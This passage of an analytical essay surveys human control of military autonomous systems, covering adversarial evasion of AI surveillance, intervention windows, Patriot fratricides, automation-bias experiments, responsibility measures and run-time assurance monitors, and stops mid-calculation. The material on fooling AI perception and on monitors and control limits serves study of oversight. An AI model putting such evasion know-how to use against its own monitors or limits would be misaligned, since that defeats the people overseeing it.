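Two members of the team used the word "autonomics" again in *Mixing Formal Methods, Machine Learning, and Human Interaction Through an Autonomics Framework* (2016), written with Coronado, Gustafson and colleagues. The F-35 fighter's maintenance and supply software was called the Autonomic Logistics Information System. It is now called the Operational Data Integrated Network, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. *Architecting Adaptive Command and Control Systems with Autonomic Computing* (Franz, Rouff and Tekeoglu, 2025), a paper for a military communications conference, uses IBM's term "autonomic computing".

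*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, comes closest to defining autonomics in terms of safety and control. It applies the proposal by Harel and colleagues to drone swarms, although it treats autonomics and autonomic computing as the same thing. The institute wants swarms that are secure, resilient and safe, with people on the loop. Each drone would verify every contact, and the swarm could discount data from a faulty or hacked member. The paper's examples are civilian, such as fighting wildfires and searching for missing people.

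A "trustworthy" military system would need to be controllable, stay within human-set limits and be resilient. None of these writers defines autonomics by these three properties, but Verma's examples involve all of them. A commander who changes the rules during a mission needs a machine that people can redirect. Human-written constraints on a learned component are limits, and Verma's proposal to test swarms under jamming and false signals concerns resilience. The properties can conflict. A drone that stops whenever it loses contact with its operator stays within human control, but an enemy can then stop it by jamming the link.

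### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

Civilian engineers can usually assume that nobody is trying to make their machine fail. Suppose a surveillance camera misses 1 percent of the people in a large and varied test. If ordinary visitors resemble the people in the test, it will miss about 1 percent of them too. But an enemy who works out what the missed people had in common can imitate them, and the camera may then miss nearly everyone the enemy sends, even though the 1 percent average was correct.

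*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues in the Australian Army's journal, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system missed them because its training data contained no people who moved like that.

The best reply is that engineers can look for the worst cases too, and can keep looking after a system enters service. West and colleagues propose a specialist unit to retrain models between engagements, within 24 to 72 hours. Their main precedent is from Ukraine in 2022, when Russian camouflage and decoys caused errors in the recognition software on small drones. Soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the software on new images and sent out a patch within days. Air forces already do something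 similar when they update the files aircraft use to recognise new enemy radars.

However, retraining comes too late for the first encounter. An army can accept a camera that misses a few Marines before it is retrained, but not a weapon that attacks a bus. Fast updates also leave little time for testing. West and colleagues want units to install new models without full recertification, within pre-approved limits and after a trial in simulation. A three-day-old model has almost no safety record, so confidence would have to come mainly from the limits.

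The critical test cases that Li and colleagues use for driving software in civilian autonomics could help test military systems, because they are closer to what an enemy would look for than an average over ordinary traffic is. But Li and colleagues could calculate those cases from measurable quantities, and nobody has a comparable scale for how confusing a new camouflage pattern will be.

Human-written logic can also fail when an enemy changes tactics. Lange and colleagues compared a scripted patrol with one that had learned its tactics in simulation. With seven vehicles and threats that could appear on any of four sides, the scripted patrol missed an average of 2.37 threats and the learned patrol missed 2.47, which is not a significant difference. When the threats came from only two sides, the scripted patrol missed 7.98 and the learned patrol missed 3.94, although the learned patrol had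 not trained on that situation. With eleven vehicles and threats from all four sides, the learned patrol missed none, while the scripted patrol still missed 2.32.

These results count against Verma's preference for human-written planning, at least in one simple simulation. But the learned tactics were so hard to understand that the researchers had to watch the vehicles for some time and "essentially guess" why they moved as they did. A commander who cannot tell a clever manoeuvre from a malfunction will not know when to intervene.

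### Scarce and secret data

Learned perception depends on training examples that resemble what the machine will meet. West and colleagues warn that military data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading. A carmaker can record traffic every day, but an army at peace may have no recordings of a new enemy vehicle in combat. Secrecy makes the shortage worse, because researchers outside the armed forces cannot use classified data to build better models or check the results.

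Part of the shortage comes from poor record-keeping, which armies could improve. Bishnoi and Bakshi report that Indian reviews after operations seldom record how drones behaved under electronic attack or how well their navigation worked. There was much to record in May 2025, when Indian air defences stopped more than 50 Pakistani drones in one night. In Australia, West and colleagues find that most data from military robots never reach the people who could retrain the models, because of incompatible formats, classification rules and limited bandwidth.

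Verma would also use simulation, with libraries that represent monsoon weather, Himalayan altitudes and tropical seas. This should work reasonably well for the physical environment, because engineers can measure how rain affects a camera or thin air affects a propeller and check the simulator against those measurements. They cannot check a simulated enemy in the same way, because a real enemy may use tactics it has not used before.

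A government can allow an outside laboratory to examine classified systems, so secrecy need not prevent independent review. But Bishnoi and Bakshi report that India has no certified laboratories or dedicated test corridors for military drones, and no unified certification.

### Open methods and national advantage

Like Harel and colleagues, Verma wants the foundation to be open, but also expects it to give India a strategic advantage. These aims conflict if the public part includes the definition of a hostile act. An enemy who can read the definition can stay just short of it or trick a machine into attacking the wrong people.

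The case for national standards is strongest where local conditions matter. Verma argues that a country that adopts foreign standards also accepts foreign assumptions about law, threats and operating conditions. Tests in a simulated Western city would reveal little about how a vehicle would perform on a crowded Indian road during the monsoon. Bishnoi and Bakshi add that Western forces have mostly used drones against distant and weaker opponents. India faces two capable neighbours across disputed borders, where a drone incident may unfold within minutes.

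Bishnoi and Bakshi also recommend developing Indian AI chips and autonomy software, so that India depends less on foreign suppliers. This is separate from standards, because Indian chips would protect the forces from a foreign export ban but would not improve a vehicle's ability to recognise a ball.

Verma's larger ambition is for India to set the standard for the world. This conflicts with the article's own argument that India should avoid foreign assumptions, since other countries would have the same reason to avoid India's.

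The best approach is to share the methods and keep the data secret. Cryptographers publish encryption methods so that outsiders can look for faults, and keep only the keys secret. Countries could likewise agree on how to record a machine's perceptions or measure test coverage without revealing what any particular weapon classifies as a threat. West and colleagues suggest a similar division for Australian robots, with common interfaces based on allied or NATO standards and update tools that the defence department controls.

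But the secret part of a weapon is much larger than a key. It would probably include the trained model and the exact rules of engagement, the parts outside reviewers would most want to examine. Shared methods could therefore help each country test its own weapons, but would give other countries little reason to trust those weapons.

### Whether software can recognise a hostile act

An ontology works best for things that people can identify by their appearance and use, such as forklifts. Whether an act is hostile also depends on intention and circumstances. A small boat speeding towards a warship may carry explosives or fishermen trying to protect their nets, and its speed and course could be the same in both cases.

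India would have to settle such questions before engineers could write the answers into software, but Bishnoi and Bakshi find that it has no dedicated doctrine or defined rules of engagement for drones and autonomous systems. They also doubt that algorithms can make the judgements that the law of war requires, especially in cities. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An engineer who put a number on "excessive" would be making a legal judgement about attacks before anyone knew their circumstances.

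A defender of autonomics can reply that this judgement does not have to be built into the ontology. The ontology could define conditions that sensors can check, such as a boat's distance, its speed and whether a weapon is visible, and forbid the machine to fire unless all of them are met. Even then, the machine would refer the decision to a person. In an example from BAE Systems, a team of drones finds its target, chooses a route and selects a drone for the strike, then stops because a person must make the next decision. Used this way, the ontology can only restrict the machine, so an incomplete definition of hostility is less dangerous.

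This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what the machine has to detect. Software can easily check whether a boat has crossed a line on a map once the boat's position is known. To tell whether the crew is trying to surrender, the software has to interpret people's behaviour, probably with a learned component. The fixed rules would then depend on the same kind of component they are supposed to restrain.

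Assigning responsibility for an autonomous system's mistakes is also difficult. In *The Geopolitics Of Autonomous Weapons Technology*, Verma asks who is to blame if an AI system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The article on autonomics partly answers this by proposing that machines should be able to explain their decisions to operators and investigators. An explanation could show that the software mistook a fishing rod for a rifle, but people would still have to decide whether the programmer, the tester or the commander is responsible for the death.

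Referring the decision to a person also requires a working link and enough time. If the boat is 600 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second, it will reach the warship in 30 seconds. An officer would have to notice the alert, study the images and decide early enough for the order to take effect before the boat arrives.

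## Controllability: whether people can direct and stop the system

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop a system in time to change what it does. An officer with 30 seconds to judge an approaching boat, for example, may have full authority over the ship's weapons but decide too late to use it. Engineers use the word in a narrower sense, in which a machine can be controllable even if nobody manages to control it in practice.

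### Two meanings of "controllable"

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. Take a cart on a straight track, whose state consists of its position *p* and its speed *v*. Once a second, a motor changes the speed by an amount *u*:

*p*<sub>next</sub> = *p* + *v*

*v*<sub>next</sub> = *v* + *u*

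Suppose the cart is standing still and must stop 10 metres ahead. A push of +10 gives it a speed of 10 metres per second, and a push of −10 one second later stops it at the 10-metre mark. If the motor is strong enough, two pushes can take the cart from any start to a stop at any destination.

Engineers can test whether a system is controllable without working out the pushes. They write the system as *x*<sub>next</sub> = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* lists its *n* state variables and *u* its inputs, and check whether the columns *B*, *AB* and so on up to *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B* contain *n* independent directions. For the cart, *B* is (0, 1), because a push changes only the speed at first. *AB* is (1, 1), because a second later the new speed has changed the position too. The cart has two state variables and these two directions are independent, so it is controllable. An artillery shell in flight is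 not controllable, because it has no inputs.

The test shows that suitable inputs exist, but not whether a person could find them or how long that would take. It also requires equations for the machine's behaviour, which engineers do not have for a large learned component. To pass, a system must be able to reach every possible state, which is more than a commander needs to prevent a wrongful attack. Reaching one safe state, such as a disarmed weapon, may be enough.

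In military practice, a person can control a system only if they understand the situation, have the authority to act, have enough time and have a command that works. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO warn in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* against giving people decisions without enough time or information, because this makes the task impossible and the operator a scapegoat for a badly designed system.

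Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that operators need to understand how a weapon selects targets, where it tends to fail, and what is going on around it. They must also be able to question its output. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, repeat a common premise of the debate, that someone who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without being aware of the situation, does not have acceptable control.

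Human control depends on several conditions, and more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. An extra minute does not help an operator whose stop button does not work, or one who is sure that an airliner is a missile.

### Five powers and synthesized command

Annett and Giordano (2025) write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that people at every level of command must be able to initiate, monitor, intervene in, redirect or terminate action. For example, the commander of an uncrewed patrol boat would initiate a search, monitor the boat's contacts and intervene to keep it away from a fishing fleet. The commander could also redirect it to another bay or terminate the mission. Some machines may allow only some of these actions. The crew of a Phalanx gun can switch it on and off, but has little chance to redirect it between detection and firing.

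Under Annett and Giordano's model, synthesized command, software that combines intelligence reports or classifies sensor data could work with some latitude, but designating and engaging targets would need immediate human evaluation and approval. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field would stay in contact with the machine and be able to override or halt it. Whenever its logic, sensors or behaviour went wrong, the machine would have to produce a signal that a person could recognise in time to respond. An archive would record the machine's actions and its operators' instructions.

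Annett and Giordano concede that human involvement causes some delay, but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement. They believe that only human reasoning, and no current or emerging algorithm, can assess whether an attack is proportionate.

That is a good reply when the target is a parked truck, because waiting a few minutes may allow a second look and rarely does much harm, but not when a missile is on its way and any decision must come before impact. The claim about algorithms may also not last. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, expected that future weapons would almost certainly outperform people at telling combatants from civilians and at estimating the likely harm to civilians. Annett and Giordano's argument about accountability is stronger. They want every use of force to remain attributable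 to human judgement, and a more accurate machine would not by itself achieve that.

Annett and Giordano also want supervisors to keep the chain of accountability working without failure at the point of engagement, but they offer no test of whether people can meet that standard.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the moment a person could know that a system is about to act wrongly and the last moment at which stopping it would help. An invented example shows how short it can be. An object appears on a base's radar, and if it is a missile it will hit the base in 30 seconds. The crew must launch an interceptor at least 10 seconds before impact. The software takes 6 seconds to detect the object and show it as a track, which is the radar's running record of one moving object. The operator therefore has

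30 − 10 − 6 = 14 seconds

to decide whether the track is a missile or an airliner. If the operator needs 10 seconds per track, there are 4 to spare. But if two tracks appear together, the operator needs 20 seconds and has only 14.

If nobody has judged the second track, the base would hold its fire with a person in the loop, and a missile would get through. It would fire with a person on the loop, killing the passengers if the track was an airliner.

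Faster software would help only a little. Even instant detection would leave 20 seconds, exactly enough for an operator to handle two tracks without hesitating. A longer-range radar could show the objects 6 seconds earlier, but it would have to detect a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second from 6 kilometres further away. A second operator would solve the problem for two tracks but not for three.

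A command to abort the interceptor in flight would also give the operator more time. If the interceptor flies for 5 seconds, the operator has up to 19 seconds to prevent a wrongful hit, one second less than two tracks require. The extra time helps only against mistaken shots, because the interceptor must already have launched to stop a real missile.

According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, people who control a machine as events unfold have the latest information but may have no time to think it through, while people who decide beforehand have time but lack that information. When there is too little time for any human decision, people have to rely on limits they set in advance.

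### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it ready to work alone again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

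Suppose a surveillance drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to 60 ÷ 15 = 4 others, so the fan-out is 5. If fog cuts the neglect time to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 3. If decoys then make each situation harder to understand and double the interaction time to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 2.

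These numbers are upper limits because they assume that the drones need attention one at a time and that the operator never rests. In the original case, each drone needs attention for 15 of every 75 seconds. If those needs arise independently, at least two of the five drones will need attention at once about 26 percent of the time, even before any queue has built up. One of them may then have to wait 15 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a drone that has strayed from its search pattern, but it is too long for a weapon with a 14-second intervention window.

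Greater autonomy should raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time, but the operator then sees less of each vehicle and may need longer to work out what it has been doing. If the neglect time rises from 60 to 240 seconds and the interaction time from 15 to 60 seconds, the fan-out is still 5, but the operator now has to understand situations that have developed unobserved for four minutes.

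### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army learned how hard supervision can be from Patriot, an air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

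The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the results looked good. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation, which Bode and Watts cite, later put the overall share below 9 percent. By then the Army trusted the system so much that it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

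Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The battery had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to its crew to be working normally. The battery's software used criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Bode and Watts add that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made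 the decision.

The lieutenant had the authority to hold fire and more time than the operator in the invented example. But the crew did not understand the aircraft in front of it or how the software could be wrong.

Commanders then tried to restore a human check by having crews keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

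In this case the machine carried out the command at once, but the officer did not know what the command would do. A stop or start command gives people control only if they can predict its effect in the machine's current mode.

Madison and colleagues describe briefings that armies use to catch such misunderstandings between people. Subordinates repeat the mission in their own words and explain how they plan to carry it out, so that the commander can correct them before they start. A control station could do something similar by showing that "ready" would now cause an immediate launch and asking for confirmation. This would take a few seconds of the intervention window, but it might have saved the pilot.

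An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley called this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and Hawley doubts they knew they had engaged an F-18. The recommended reprimand is close to the scapegoating that van Diggelen and colleagues warn about.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. The restriction left them hardly able to defend against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, but luckily no more came.

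### Why supervision fails

The two aircraft were among only 11 Patriot engagements, too few to establish a reliable error rate. The explanation for the failures is better supported because it agrees with decades of research on automation. Hawley summarised that research in a 1992 paper for the air-defence community, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

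A supervisor has little to do while the machine works but must act quickly and correctly when it fails. The general who asked for an investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it very hard to stay vigilant when nothing unusual happens for hours. They also lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over. Training helps only to a limited extent, because the situations that require a person to step in are extreme and therefore difficult to rehearse.

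Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The US rules for such systems required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience developers claimed to meet the requirement by having somebody sit at the controls. The Army improved its training after 2003 and accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

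Hawley would keep automatic air defence, because operators who insist on judging each missile will be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases until they know when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

The Patriot cases show that a person's presence is a weak safeguard, but they do not show that people would have done better without automation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system. Madison and colleagues recall the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people after poor intelligence and communication led US forces to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target.

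### Air defence beyond Patriot

Bode and Watts examined whether other air-defence weapons have the same problem. They catalogued the automated and autonomous functions of 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As these weapons took over more tasks, their operators went from controlling them to watching them. They call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have too little to do for most of a shift, then too much to do when an attack comes.

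One of Bode and Watts's cases is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces were on the highest alert, and their headquarters had warned several times of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account, the operator mistook the airliner for one of these missiles, tried to get authorisation to fire and could not get through. The radar's short range left about ten seconds to decide. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain whether the battery was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because the software was unlikely to have classified an airliner as a cruise missile.

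If accounts of the shootdown of Flight 752 are right, a human operator chose to fire, but had too little time, misunderstood the situation and could not reach anyone who could correct the mistake. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would therefore not have saved the airliner.

Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that decades of such weapons have led governments to accept a very small human role as normal. Their evidence only partly supports this. Their catalogue can show how widespread automated functions are, but the four cases they examine in detail are all failures. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air-defence systems, and the study does not count the times an operator correctly stopped one from firing. It therefore shows how human control can come to exist in name only, but not how often this happens.

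### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers also use experiments to measure how strongly people trust machines, because accidents are too rare to provide enough data. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

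In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience into one index and estimated how likely people at different levels were to change their answer after advice from an AI. The probability was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not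 enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to trust AI too much than no course would.

However, a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so they may have had good reason to take almost any advice. The experiment shows who is easily swayed, but this measure does not separate sensible trust from automation bias.

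In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

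Those percentages understate the problem. Judging by the number of trials, they appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that 18.2 percent of the civilians' answers and 8.3 percent of the cadets' were wrong because they followed the AI. The cadets still did much better, but a weapon that made many mistakes would be dangerous if its crew accepted one in twelve of them.

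Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This result is doubtful. If the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, participants would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice to reach that figure. The study counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, so the 45 percent probably includes many trials in which participants started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

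The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. They took the test three years after the civilians, and all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. An experiment that gave the training to a random half of the cadets would better test whether it explains the advantage.

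The cadets also paid attention to how the researchers described their adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Giving weight to such descriptions is sensible if they are reliable, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. The Patriot crews had also been told that their system was reliable.

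Neither experiment covers the long, uneventful watch that Hawley describes. Participants received a prompt every time and worked for minutes rather than hours. The cadet study lasted a median of 12 minutes and could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine did not raise an alarm. The results therefore probably understate how hard supervision is in a real control station.

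### Measuring the operator's share

Even if an operator approves every attack, the machine may in effect determine the outcome. Douer and Meyer's ResQu measure, short for "responsibility quantification", puts a number on the person's contribution. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an event has several possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

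*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain result has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who makes the final decision, Douer and Meyer define the operator's responsibility as

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

where *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is the outcome, to engage or not. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. In their model this remainder can only come from the person. The result ranges from 0, if the machine's classification settles everything, to 1, if it has no bearing on what happens.

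As a simplified case, suppose that a machine sounds an alarm for half of the objects it sees. The operator departs from its advice 5 percent of the time, equally often after an alarm and after silence. Overall, the operator still engages half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the machine's advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

0.05 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.95 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

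The person therefore accounts for about 29 percent of the outcome's uncertainty. This is far more than 5 percent because rare departures are hard to predict.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model weapon in which the person and the machine each observe different signs of whether an object is a target. They assumed that the operator and the machine's designers value hits and mistakes in the same way. If the machine distinguishes targets more than twice as well as the person, the person's responsibility falls below 20 percent, and at three times as well it is close to zero. A rational operator would follow such a machine's advice, even with full authority to overrule it. Responsibility rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how serious a mistake is, because the operator then has reason to reject advice from a more capable machine.

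In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator is in or on the loop, because approving an attack and declining to stop it are the same choice. Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. This follows for a rational operator with unlimited time, but the model doesn't include time limits. In the example with two missile tracks, the two arrangements led to opposite results once the operator ran out of time. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system's behaviour does not change over time and that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is, which was not true of the Patriot crews.

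Another limitation is that the measure captures how independent the outcome is of the machine, rather than how well the person judges. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores a perfect 1. One who always does the opposite of what the machine advises scores 0, because the advice then predicts the outcome exactly. An operator who carefully checks every target and finds the machine right each time also scores 0, as does one who approves everything without looking.

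The measure also averages over all cases, although a single case can matter more than the rest. If an operator overruled the same machine in one case out of a thousand, and each override saved an airliner, the operator's score would be about 0.01.

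## Limits that people set before the system acts

People who cannot reliably supervise a weapon while it acts can still decide beforehand where, when and against what it may act. These limits matter most when there is too little time for a person to decide whether to intervene, or when nobody can reach the weapon.

Suppose an army sends an armed drone into a valley at night to destroy tanks. Scouts have counted 12 vehicles there, all military. Nobody can contact the drone after launch, so people are off the loop. Twenty minutes later, families fleeing a nearby village drive into the valley on tractors. The limits that seemed sensible at launch now have to protect people nobody expected to be there.

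### Kinds of limit and who sets them

| Limit | Example | Who could set it | Effect once the families arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A square of 4 by 4 kilometres | The commander, outside zones that a higher headquarters has closed | None, because the tractors are inside the square |
| Duration | One hour | The commander, within the drone's endurance | Helps only if the hour ends before an attack |
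| Target type | Armoured vehicles on tracks | The defence ministry bans some types, and the commander narrows the rest | Helps if the drone can tell a tractor from a tank |
| Number of engagements | Two | The commander, or whoever decides how many missiles to load | Allows no more than two wrongful attacks |
| Conditions for aborting | Leave if more than 20 vehicles are present | The commander, with legal and technical advisers | Helps if the drone counts correctly |

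*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes a similar division of work for the American forces. The defence department could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Staffs would then complete a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Commanders could narrow the list of targets further for each phase of an operation.

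Governments and engineers set limits long before the system acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes five stages in Australia's system for controlling weapons. Law and government policy constrain the design, and testers establish what the weapon cannot do. Political and military leaders choose the weapon and its operating parameters, and the government approves the deployment. Commanders then apply rules of engagement and targeting orders.

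A weapon's hardware can limit what it does even if its software fails completely. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that a weapon with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

Area and duration matter because they determine how much can change after launch. If civilians enter the valley at random, on average once every five hours, the chance that some will arrive during a one-hour mission is

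1 − *e*<sup>−1/5</sup> ≈ 18 percent

The risk is about 3 percent for a ten-minute mission. But the drone would have less time to find a hidden tank, so a commander who lowers the risk this way gets a less useful weapon.

Two American munitions illustrate this trade-off. An artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor released two submunitions that searched a circle about 150 metres across as they fell. The Army used it in Iraq in 2003, and Deveraux reports that it destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition could search a much larger area for longer. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as saying that leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially as the search area or mission time grew.

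### Run-time assurance

A drone can still cross a boundary that is set only in a written order. Run-time assurance is one way to enforce the boundary. A simple, verified monitor checks each action a complex controller proposes and substitutes a safe one if the proposed action would break a limit. Engineers can verify the monitor thoroughly because it is small, even if they cannot verify the controller.

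Suppose that the drone in the valley can hover. It flies towards the edge of its area at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The monitor checks its course once a second:

1. The controller proposes an action, which is to fly straight on for another second.
2. The monitor calculates where this would leave the drone and whether it could still stop inside the boundary.
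3. If it could, the monitor approves the action. Otherwise it makes the drone brake at once.

At 80 metres from the boundary, the monitor approves another second of flight, because the drone will still have 60 metres in which to stop. At 60 metres it refuses, because another second would leave only 40. The drone brakes and stops 10 metres inside the boundary. Flying on for that second would not have taken the drone across the boundary, but it would have made crossing unavoidable. The monitor therefore has to check whether the proposed action will leave a safe one available afterwards.

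The calculation depends on accurate inputs. If the navigation system overestimates the drone's distance from the edge by 15 metres, the same calculation, though correct, lets the drone stop 5 metres past the edge. Engineers can add a margin for errors of a known size.

Someone also has to choose the safe substitute action. A hovering drone can wait, but a missile in flight cannot, so its designers might make it dive into empty ground. Holding fire is usually safe for a weapon that hunts tanks, but not for one that defends against missiles.

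### The F-16's automatic recovery

The US Air Force began fielding a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid a crash, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

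By the early 2020s the system had saved at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dived at more than 600 knots before the software pulled it up. The count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but flight recordings are convincing evidence of individual rescues like this one.

The system waits until the last moment to act because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off software that kept interrupting them. They can also cancel a recovery.

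In this case the machine overrides the person. The limit still serves human wishes, because an unconscious pilot would not want to hit the ground. A weapon could likewise have a boundary that its commander cannot lift alone. This would block some rash or mistaken orders, but it would also stop the commander from quickly correcting a misplaced boundary.

The F-16's record supports limits on place much better than limits on targets, because mountains do not move and surveyors have already mapped them. No map shows families arriving on tractors, so a monitor would have to rely on learned perception to protect them, as it would to recognise a surrender.

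### How errors in perception weaken a limit

Even an accurate classifier can turn a strict limit on targets into a loose one. Suppose that an area contains 1,000 vehicles, and the rules permit attacks on only 10 of them. A classifier finds 95 percent of the permitted targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 wrong

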